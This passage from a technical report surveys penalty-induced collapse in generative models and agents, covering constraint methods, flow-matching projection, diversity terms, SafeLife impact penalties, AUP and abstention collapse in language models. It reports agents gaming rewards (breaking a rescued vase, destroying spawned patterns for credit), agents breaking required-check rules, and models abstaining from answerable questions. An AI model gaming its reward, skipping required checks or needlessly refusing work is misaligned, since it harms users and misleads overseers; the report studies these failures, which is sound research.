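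Ramirez and colleagues consider a loss of cos x and a cost of sin x, with x between 0° and 90°. Plotted against each other, the loss and cost form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. If the cost can be at most 0.5, the best choice is x = 30°, where the loss is 0.87. But any penalty weight on the cost below 1 leads to x = 90°, where the loss is 0 and the cost is 1, and any weight above 1 leads to x = 0°, where the loss is 1 and the cost is 0. Without damping, the Lagrangian method oscillated or got stuck at one of these endpoints. With enough damping, it found the best point for every budget they tested.

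Generative models can often avoid such a bulge by mixing outputs. If a model produces 0° and 90° half the time each, its average loss and average cost are both 0.5, whereas a single angle with the same cost has a loss of 0.87. For a model that can represent any distribution, the curve never bulges under the objectives in this report, which is why a fixed weight could reach every budget in the ink example. Real networks can still produce a bulge, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not mix their outputs.

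The curve can also have straight stretches. In the earlier example of a per-token penalty, the average length drops from 1,517 to 200 tokens at the penalty where the model switches to guessing medium questions. If the budget is 1,000 tokens, which is between these two lengths, the best policy is to work through about 61% of the medium questions and guess the rest, for an accuracy of about 62%. No fixed penalty makes this mixture the only best policy, because at the switching point all mixtures of the two policies earn the same reward.

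### The case for keeping penalties

Ramirez and colleagues also list five arguments against their position. A penalty may fit better when the quantity is a preference with no natural threshold. Fixed penalties are simple to implement, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, particularly when each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the cost. A model that meets a constraint on its training data may also violate it on new data.

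They reply that the last two problems affect penalties as well, and that convenience doesn't justify softening a non-negotiable requirement. This is persuasive for such requirements, but many of the penalties in this report don't enforce one. For example, there is no fixed limit on the ink in a digit, so a builder who sets one has to guess a threshold instead of a weight. The threshold is still easier to reason about, because the builder can first measure the average ink in the training data.

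Their criticism doesn't apply to penalties that are zero unless the constraint is violated, such as the square of the excess over a limit. The minimum mask size that Bielski and Favaro used works the same way.

### Building validity into the output

A budget on the average allows individual outputs to exceed it, so requiring every output to comply can affect variety quite differently. A rule that no picture may use more than 2 units of ink removes the 4-unit pictures completely and leaves the other two kinds at 62.5% and 37.5%, with an average of 1.375 units. An average budget of 1.5 units is only slightly looser, but it keeps the 4-unit pictures at 8% or 9%.

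*GenCO* (Ferber, Zharmagambetov et al., 2024) guarantees that outputs meet the constraints by ending the generator with a solver, a program that finds the best solution allowed by a set of strict rules. The network turns noise into an objective, and the solver returns the valid object that best fits it. Training computes the loss on this object and passes an approximate gradient back through the solver.

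The method was tested on levels for a *Zelda*-style game, in which the player must be able to collect a key and reach the exit. The older approach trains an ordinary GAN and then repairs each level it generates. All three versions in the table produce only playable levels.

| | Unique levels | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN, repaired afterwards | 52% | 0.94 |
| Solver in training, discriminator frozen | 22% | 0.98 |
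| Solver in training, discriminator updated | 99.5% | 0.82 |

Every row has the same guarantee, but the share of unique levels ranges from 22% to 99.5%. Ferber and colleagues explain that a GAN can get past its discriminator with small differences between unfinished levels, many of which the repair then turns into the same playable level. With the solver inside the training loop, the discriminator receives the finished levels and can learn to recognize repeats. A frozen discriminator can't learn this, which probably explains the 22%.

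The three versions rank in the opposite order on coverage. Most tiles in these levels are empty floor, so a nearly empty level can be closer to many real levels than a realistic one with slightly shifted walls. Ferber and colleagues therefore distrust the measure here, and the repaired levels in their sample pictures do look rather empty, which supports their view.

A second experiment separates the effect of the solver from that of the task objective. The team generated designs for small devices that route light, and the solver ensured that every design satisfied the manufacturing rules. When they trained only on how well the devices worked, the designs performed perfectly, but only 47% were unique and coverage was 0.036. When they added a loss for reproducing known designs, performance stayed perfect, every design was unique, and coverage rose to 0.738, so the variety came mainly from the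 data.

### Valid paths across blank maps

Ferber and colleagues also trained a GAN to draw strategy-game maps while keeping the total cost of the lowest-cost route between opposite corners low. Mountains and lakes have high crossing costs. A fixed network estimates the terrain costs from the image, and a solver finds the route, so the route is always valid. The weight γ multiplies the route's total cost.

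| Weight γ | Route cost | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.45 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 27.66 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.001 | 23.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.003 | 23.76 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.005 | 18.02 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Density measures how many real maps lie near each generated one. As γ rises to 0.001, the route cost falls by a third and coverage falls only slightly. At 0.01, the generator produces blank images, on which the route cost is zero. This result is closer to the blank page than the fading waves of Burgers' equation are, although the penalty is on a route rather than on ink.

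Ferber and colleagues suggest that the combinatorial nature of the problem may be responsible. A simpler explanation is that a blank image has the lowest possible cost and the solver allows it, because the solver's rules guarantee a valid path but don't require a map. A target for the route's cost, say 24, would have removed the reason to lower it further.

### Projecting onto the feasible set

Physical constraints are often equations, and a sampler can impose them on a model that is already trained. The usual model for this is flow matching, which learns a velocity that carries each point of noise to a finished sample. Utkarsh, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching*, correct the samples along the way. At each step, their method

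1. runs the model quickly to the end to predict a finished field $u_1$,
2. moves $u_1$ to the nearest field that satisfies a linear approximation of the constraint,
3. goes back along a straight line from the corrected field towards the original noise, stops at the noise level of the next step, and adjusts the result slightly to reduce any remaining error.

If $h(u)=0$ is the constraint and J is the matrix of its derivatives at $u_1$, the correction is

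$$u_{\text{proj}}=u_1-J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}h(u_1)$$

For instance, if four values must add up to 100 and the prediction adds up to 92, the formula adds 2 to each. A full projection at the end removes any remaining violation.

One advantage of projection over a penalty is that it doesn't favour the trivial solution. A field of zeros may satisfy the constraint, but projection moves a sample to the nearest valid field, which for a tall wave is normally another tall wave. Utkarsh and colleagues report that projection produced sharp shocks for Burgers' equation where the uncorrected model smeared them, with no violation of the imposed constraints.

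Projection doesn't guarantee the right distribution, though. If a model's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and a rule says they must not exceed 1, discarding the invalid outputs leaves an even spread between 0 and 1, while projecting them puts half of all outputs at exactly 1. Projection also can't create variety that the model lacks, since it moves each sample only as far as necessary to satisfy the constraint.

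The designers of these methods acknowledge the problem. *Chance-constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-aware Generation* (Liang, 2025) attributes part of it to projecting half-finished samples onto a set defined for clean ones. Utkarsh and colleagues avoid the most direct form of this mistake by correcting a predicted clean field. *Gradient-Free Generation for Hard-Constrained Systems* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) also avoids it, by alternating between extrapolating to a finished sample, correcting it and interpolating back. This method needs no gradients, but Utkarsh and colleagues note that it was tested only on simple linear constraints.

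Christopher, Warner and Fioretto (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching*, attribute the problem to the mismatch between a model trained without projection and a sampler that uses it. They include the projection in training, much as Ferber and colleagues include the solver. *MintFlow* (2026) does not change the model but searches for the smallest change to an intermediate state that makes the final sample comply. *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows* (2026) aims to certify compliance without solving a projection problem at every step. All of these methods aim to guarantee validity, and the match to the data is measured afterwards.

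### Steps that improve both losses

Baldan and colleagues keep the physical penalty in training but change how they combine it with the task loss. Their method, which they adopt from earlier work on training with several losses, takes the gradient of each loss, removes the part that lies along the other gradient, and scales what remains to length 1. It then adds the two results, and the update follows the direction of this sum.

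For example, suppose the task gradient is (1, 0) and the residual's gradient is (−8, 6), which is ten times as long and partly opposed. Simply adding them gives (−7, 6), and because training steps against the gradient, the update would raise the task loss. Removing each gradient's overlap with the other and scaling the results to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Their sum is (0.6, 1.8), and a small step against it lowers both losses. The residual's gradient no longer dominates, which addresses the likely cause of the collapse on Bastek and colleagues' circle.

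The guarantee is that, within one small step on one batch, the residual can't improve at the expense of the denoising error. This protects variety to the extent that the denoising error reflects it. It doesn't ensure a zero residual or determine which endpoint training should reach, since there are usually many Pareto optimal endpoints, where any improvement in one loss worsens the other. The method replaces a manual weight with a fixed rule that treats both directions equally, which is also a choice about the trade-off. Because the retests on Darcy flow conflict, it is unclear how well this choice preserves the distribution.

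### Learning from invalid examples

Engineers often have no formula for whether a design is valid, but they do have examples of designs that failed. They can train a classifier on these examples and use its output as a penalty. Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, using a variational autoencoder on points spread evenly over a square with many circular holes. The share of invalid points fell from 14.2% to 0.06%, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also fell, from 0.75 to 0.35.

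They explain that a model trained for validity plays safe by avoiding the boundary of the valid region, and so leaves part of that region empty. The Rumi-GAN mentioned earlier has a further weakness. Its discriminator puts invalid examples and generated samples in the same class, so it never learns directly what separates valid designs from invalid ones. Regenwetter and colleagues use three classes instead (valid, invalid and generated) and add a term that rewards diversity:

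$$L_{\text{div}}=-\frac{1}{B}\log\det S$$

B is the number of samples in the batch and S is the table of similarities between them. For a batch of two samples with similarity s, the determinant of S is 1 − s². The loss is 0.14 at s = 0.5, 1.96 at s = 0.99, and infinite for identical samples.

They varied the weight of this term on the square with holes and on a set of clusters whose centres are invalid. Each cell shows the share of invalid samples, followed by the F1 score.

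| Diversity weight | Clusters, two classes | Clusters, three classes | Holes, two classes | Holes, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25%, 0.49 | 0.33%, 0.63 | 0.52%, 0.75 | 0.84%, 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.63%, 0.63 | 0.40%, 0.70 | 1.36%, 0.82 | 0.73%, 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.80%, 0.65 | 0.55%, 0.79 | 2.94%, 0.84 | 2.01%, 0.86 |

More diversity generally means more invalid samples, because spreading the samples out brings them closer to the boundary. The size of the trade-off depends on the discriminator. For the clusters, the three-class discriminator at a weight of 0.2 is better on both measures than the two-class discriminator at 0.1. Even the worst invalidity rate in the table, 2.94%, is below the 4.39% of a plain GAN on the same problem.

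The quality of the invalid examples also matters. On images of load-bearing structures, which must be in one piece, a plain GAN produced disconnected structures 33% of the time. Artificial negatives, made by adding loose fragments to good designs, reduced this to 18% with the three-class version. Negatives taken from a plain GAN's failures reduced it to 15%. One batch of 32 structures from the two-class version contained only a handful of distinct designs.

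Discarding designs that a classifier predicts are invalid improves validity even more. But about 94% of the ship hulls were invalid, and the team estimates that a plain model with this filter would take 33 times as long per hull as a model trained on invalid examples.

### Diversity terms have trivial solutions too

A diversity term is a side objective like any other, and a model can satisfy it in unwanted ways. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *PD-GAN*, wanted several different ways to fill a hole in a photograph. An existing loss rewards pairs of outputs for differing in their pixels:

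$$L=\frac{\|z_1-z_2\|_1}{\|x_1-x_2\|_1+\varepsilon}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the images made from the noise inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, and ε prevents division by zero. No two images differ more in their pixels than an all-black one and an all-white one, and training did push the results towards these. The loss also changed the part of the photograph outside the hole. The team replaced pixel distance with distance in the internal features of a network trained to recognize objects, and restricted the comparison to the hole. Two blank rectangles are less far apart by that measure.

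Better features don't remove the problem. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) leave the image generator unchanged and adjust the starting noise of four images until the set is more varied. When they measured variety by differences in colour histograms, the images tended towards plain backgrounds in different solid colours. Under DreamSim, a distance designed to match human perception, the procedure sometimes just blurred an image. Under another perceptual distance, objects that were missing at the start, such as a surfboard named in the prompt, stayed missing.

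These objectives all average over pairs, so one outlier can raise the result. Suppose three of four images are identical and the fourth has nothing in common with them. Three of the six pairs are at distance 1 and the rest at 0, so the average distance is 0.5, the same as for four images that all differ from one another by 0.5. The Vendi score, which depends on the whole table of similarities, is about 1.8 effective images for the first set and about 2.9 for the second. In Harrington and colleagues' user study, people preferred the sets optimized with whole-set scores of this kind.

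Optimizing such a diversity score on the generator SDXL-Turbo raised the Vendi score from 2.0 to 4.0, the maximum for four images, and a human preference score rose slightly from 0.284 to 0.292. On the larger Flux.1 [schnell], the Vendi score rose from 2.0 to 2.8, but the preference score fell from 0.304 to 0.293. The procedure also rewards quality and uses two thresholds. It stops once the set is varied enough, and it can return an image to an earlier state if its quality drops too far. Diversity terms, like penalties, thus benefit from a threshold beyond which there is no more to gain.

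### Matching the remedy to the failure

The table sets the remedies against the failures they address, including the gradual and anchored penalties from earlier sections.

| Failure | Remedy | Effect on validity | Remaining risk to variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure continues after the output is good enough | Threshold with an adjustable weight | Meets the budget on average, if training converges | Costly kinds still shrink, and a bad threshold demands collapse |
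| The model leaves an object out before it has learned to draw it | Gradual penalty, or training on data first | No guarantee | Shortcuts that remain easy later |
| The penalty favours solutions where errors cost little | Anchored penalty | No guarantee | Fading at very high weights |
| The penalty's gradient overwhelms the task's | Conflict-free combination of gradients | No guarantee | Depends on the endpoint that training reaches |
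| Even one invalid output is unacceptable | Solver or projection | Every output obeys the stated rules | Valid outputs can repeat or pile up at the boundary |
| The model doesn't know where the valid region ends | Invalid examples in training | Fewer invalid outputs | The model avoids the boundary and can collapse |
| Valid outputs are too alike | Diversity term, preferably with a threshold | Often slightly worse | Outputs can differ in ways that nobody wanted |

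## What collapse shows about specifying side objectives

A problem similar to the blank page occurs with agents, which are systems that take a series of actions to reach a goal. In *Worrying about the Vase*, TurnTrout quotes the standard example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016). A robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. Since the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over.

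The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could damage countless other things, and nobody can list them all. Researchers have therefore tried to penalize change in general. An impact penalty compares the state of the world s with a baseline state s′ and subtracts the difference d from the reward r:

$$r-\lambda\,d(s,s')$$

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) finds that an impact penalty's baseline, measure of difference and weight are all hard to choose. Suppose the baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had never acted, and the robot earns a reward for saving a vase. It may save the vase, collect the reward and then break the vase, because breaking it returns the world to the baseline. A penalty that counts every change, whoever causes it, may also lead the robot to stop people from changing things.

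Several research groups instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) points out that this baseline ensures that not acting incurs no penalty. That is sensible, but it also makes inaction a trivial way to minimize the penalty, just as leaving a page blank minimizes a penalty on ink.

### Penalty weights in SafeLife

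*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a game for measuring side effects, played on a grid of live and dead cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three live neighbours, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The agent earns points for filling blue squares with live cells or for removing red ones. Green patterns, often fragile, lie in the way and earn it no points. Side effects are the difference between the green patterns at the end and those that would have existed if the agent had done nothing.

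Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a sweep over penalty weights in this game. When the task was to create patterns, agents could get a fairly high reward or few side effects, but not both. The sweep used a combined score:

$$75\,(\text{reward})+25\left(1-\frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right)-200\,(\text{side effects})$$

An agent that does nothing earns no reward, uses all 1,000 steps and causes no side effects, so it scores 0. Every agent in the pattern-creation sweep scored below 0.

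This was not true of pattern removal, where agents tended to get high positive scores. Small penalty weights made little difference there, but above about 0.35 performance dropped quickly, and side effects fell only after performance did. An agent that gains about the same from each removal, and does about the same damage each time, would give up all the removals at nearly the same penalty weight. In the navigation task, where the agent only has to reach an exit, no weight produced agents that reliably avoided the fragile patterns.

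Wainwright and Eckersley had earlier trained agents with a penalty of λ for each cell that differed from its starting state. The last column of the table gives the combined score for their averages, counting only damage to green patterns. The yellow patterns come from "spawners", which create new cells at random. The calculation assumes both sources measure reward and side effects as fractions of their maximum.

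| Task, with spawners | λ | Task completed | Green damage | Yellow change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 0 | 48% | 0.27 | 0.09 | −15 |
| | 0.5 | 39% | 0.22 | 0.09 | −15 |
| | 1.0 | 29% | 0.23 | 0.10 | −24 |
| | 1.5 | 3% | 0.07 | 0.27 | −12 |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 23 |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 | 7 |
| | 1.0 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 | 2 |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 | −1 |

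The result for pattern creation holds here too, and the best of its four agents does almost nothing. But this depends on the factor of 200. The agent without a penalty gains 39 points for its achievements and loses 54 for its damage. If the factor were below about 146, it would outscore an agent that does nothing. The score therefore includes its own penalty weight, which someone had to choose.

The yellow column shows a different problem. In the removal task, a penalty of 0.5 raised the change in yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. The penalty counted every newly spawned cell as a deviation from the start, so the agents earned credit for destroying new patterns. Wainwright and Eckersley chose the penalty because it is easy to calculate, though they had expected it to do badly in changing environments.

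### Penalizing lost options

Attainable Utility Preservation, or AUP, measures change by its effect on what the agent could still achieve. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied it to SafeLife. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where R is the task reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Each $Q_i$ estimates how much future reward the agent could collect if it pursued some other goal i from then on. Breaking a vase changes this amount for any goal that involves the vase. Pushing a crate changes it only a little if the agent can push the crate back.

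The other goals need not be ones that anybody cares about. The team used a single goal, generated by compressing random observations of the game into one number. They suggest that destroying patterns reduces the agent's ability to achieve many different goals, so one arbitrary goal can stand in for the rest.

The table compares AUP with an agent trained without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
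|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% of the unpenalized agent's |
| Create patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 111% of the unpenalized agent's | 39% |
| Remove patterns, easy levels | About equal | About 75% |

AUP thus clearly reduced reward on only one of the four tasks. A penalty can't raise the reward of an agent that already earns the maximum, so the gain with spawners means the unpenalized agent had not fully learned the task. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also helped the agent learn.

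If AUP changed Wainwright and Eckersley's unpenalized figures by the same proportions, including an episode length of 67%, the pattern-creation score would rise from −15 to about 29. This estimate is rough because Turner and colleagues evaluated agents on the same few levels used for training. But it suggests that changing the penalty, rather than tuning its weight, might let an agent score higher than it would by doing nothing.

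AUP doesn't remove the trivial solution. λ rose gradually during training, by default to 0.1. With a final value of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

### Keeping a reason to act

Language-model agents can also stop acting, which Li and Shi (2026) call the "inaction trap" in *RLVP*. When they trained agents on a penalty with no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run. Agents trained only on results completed tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode, for example by acting before a required check.

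Li and Shi recommend penalizing specific forbidden actions that a program can detect, and never penalizing lack of progress alone, because an agent can avoid that penalty by taking no steps. The reward for results has to remain the agent's main incentive. They pair each penalty with a credit for the permitted alternative, such as making the required check. The agent also has to encounter the permitted behaviour early in training, so they include a few scripted demonstrations.

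On a benchmark of command-line tasks, this approach reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the agents weren't avoiding harm by doing nothing. However, they completed only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would affect a capable agent's success.

Like the on-off inputs in the molecule experiment, the credit for a permitted action helps train the model on what to do as well as what to avoid.

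### What an objective leaves out

Designers use impact penalties because objectives are incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves conditions under which an incomplete objective must do harm. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes, and human utility rises with each. A constraint limits the attributes jointly, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. A robot receives a proxy objective that rises with some attributes and ignores the others, and it increases this proxy as far as the constraint allows.

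If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources for an attribute in the proxy, so the proxy could still rise and the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. Utility is then 16. If the system optimizes a proxy that contains only revenue and engagement, and the two attributes within each pair stay equal, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1 as diversity and well-being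 drop to zero, although the proxy rises throughout.

The minimum of zero limits the loss here, but the main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. It states that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. The theorem also requires that, for any given level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this holds when further gains in each attribute are worth less and less relative to the resources they use.

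When developers fine-tune a generator on a reward without a KL penalty, the objective omits variety. Probabilities must sum to one, so giving any probability to a lower-scoring kind of output reduces the average reward. Fine-tuning should therefore leave very little variety, which is what Clark and colleagues saw when they rewarded attractive images.

The theorem does not match collapse exactly, however. If all good outputs earn the same reward, the model can vary its outputs without losing reward, so a collapse needs another explanation, such as random drift. When training includes the likelihood of real data or a KL penalty, the objective already accounts for variety but may not give it enough weight. The theorem's unlimited loss also doesn't carry over easily, because variety can't fall below a single kind of output. How bad that is depends on what people need the generator for.

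One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study is to have the robot keep all omitted attributes constant. If the proxy also values the included attributes as people do, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. A KL penalty is a loose version of this, since it keeps a model close to all of the original model's behavior, including the unwanted parts. Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly. In the example, the system should pursue revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and then somebody has to change the proxy or stop the system.

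That second remedy assumes the robot wastes nothing. If it might sacrifice a large amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, no one, including the designer, can guarantee a better result than switching it off immediately would give.

### Was it the objective, the weight or the training?

A collapse can mean that the objective measures the wrong thing, that the penalty weight is too high, or that training missed a better solution. A useful test is to compare the collapsed model's total loss with that of a model whose outputs are more varied, such as an earlier version of the same model, using the penalty weight from training for both.

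Suppose that a generator of blank pages has a task loss of 3 and uses no ink, while a varied digit generator has a task loss of 1 and averages 80 dark pixels. The varied generator has the lower total loss whenever

$$1+80\lambda<3,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda<0.025$$

If the blank pages appeared at λ = 0.01, training failed to find a better solution that existed. If they appeared at λ = 0.05, blanks scored better than this alternative on the objective, and the builder should try lower weights. If a lower weight gives thin strokes and all ten digits, the original weight was too high. If the 8s always disappear before the strokes become thin enough, the penalty measures the wrong thing, because it counts ink when the builder cares about stroke width.

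Comparing the trained generator with an alternative can prove that training failed but not that it succeeded, because a better alternative may not have been tried. For a GAN, both generators also need to be evaluated with the same newly trained discriminator. A fixed penalty weight can't reach every trade-off, so the builder should try a threshold constraint before giving up on the penalty.

Earlier cases fit this scheme fairly well. The *Super Mario Bros.* generator stopped producing pipes because training failed. The weight probably caused the blank strategy-game maps, since a smaller one cut the route cost and kept most of the coverage. It is less clear why some AUP agents stood still. Turner and colleagues explain that if λ is too large, the agent has no time to adapt and avoids the penalty by doing nothing, which would be a training failure. They could check this by scoring the agent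 trained at λ = 0.1 under the higher weight. If it scored better than standing still, their explanation would be right.

Machine translation offers a clear case of a wrong objective. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) defines two kinds of error. In a search error, the program fails to find the translation that the model scores highest. In a model error, the model gives a worse translation a higher score. Stahlberg and Byrne's exhaustive search often returned an empty translation. They also tested ordinary search, which usually missed the top-scoring translation even when it kept 100 candidates at a time. These search errors made the system useful, because a perfect search would have returned far more empty translations.

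*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) documents the opposite case, in which the objective was sound but training failed. A language model earns 1 for a correct answer, loses λ for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining. The best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 80% at λ = 4.

Suppose that half of the questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 10% chance.

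| Policy at λ = 4 | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −1.375 |
| Answer nothing | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.375 |

When a model goes from answering every question to answering none, its reward can improve, so the training curve looks healthy even though the model has missed the best policy. This can happen because the model uses the same features to decide whether to answer each question, so losses on hard questions also discourage it from answering easy ones. If p is the probability of answering, the gradients of both the reward and the KL penalty contain the factor p(1 − p). At p = 0.001, this factor is only 0.4% of its value at p = 0.5, so the model gets stuck.

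Che and colleagues confirmed this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On 500 questions that it could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in a control run, the median stayed at 1.000. A larger model also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

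Their remedy is to require an answer and a confidence estimate for every question during training, and to apply the threshold only when people use the model. In the smaller model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The experiments used short factual questions and a mixture designed so that answering everything would lose points, so the collapse won't occur under every such penalty. But *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) found a similar pattern under a strict length limit, where penalizing wrong answers led to more attempts that ran out of room and fewer correct answers.

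### Where agents differ from generators

People judge a generator partly by the variety of its outputs, but they usually judge an agent by what it achieves. A robot that carries the box around the vase by the same route every day has not failed. An agent's inaction corresponds to a generator's blank page, but settling on one good method is not a defect comparable to missing 8s.

Narrow output is sometimes right for generators too. A language model should always give the same answer to 7 × 8, and some rules should have no exceptions. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) compares a rule that an agent learns from experience with one that its designers build in. In its model, the probability that the agent breaks a learned rule after n relevant experiences is α/(α + β + n), where α and β describe its initial tendency. With α = 1 and β = 9, this falls from 10% to 1% after 90 experiences but never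 reaches zero. The agent never breaks a built-in prohibition, but it also can't learn that the prohibition was a mistake.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous for an agent, though not for an image generator. Wainwright and Eckersley give the example of an agent driving a car. If its baseline is to stop acting from this moment on, taking its hands off the wheel incurs no penalty, even though the car crashes. A designer could use safe parking as the baseline instead, but would have to know in advance which default is safe in each situation.

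### How much harm collapse does

Collapse is arguably the least worrying kind of failure. An idle robot or a blank page is easy to notice and breaks nothing, whereas an agent that completes its task while breaking rules looks successful. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a way to make this comparison precise. It calls a result beneficial if the world has more value than it would have had if nobody had deployed the agent, and detrimental if it has less. A robot that knocks over a vase is slightly detrimental. A result is catastrophic only if value falls a large part of the way from that baseline to the value of a world unrelated to human preferences.

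By this measure, an agent that does nothing is usually harmless, and the reply is right about complete inaction. Li and Shi's rule-breaking agents are more worrying, because they can't be detected from a success rate alone. But the measure rests on the assumption that the world without the agent continues as before. If the agent has replaced a human driver or a nurse who answers urgent questions, its inaction leaves people worse off than if nobody had deployed it.

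Partial collapse is also much harder to notice because it can look like success. The average reward in Che and colleagues' experiments rose while the models stopped answering questions they could answer correctly, and a generator's digits can become more legible as it stops producing the difficult ones.

Even an obvious collapse can lead to harm, because a builder who finds an agent standing still will probably lower the penalty until the agent works again. In SafeLife's pattern-removal task, agents did the most damage to the green patterns at the same penalty weights where they worked well.
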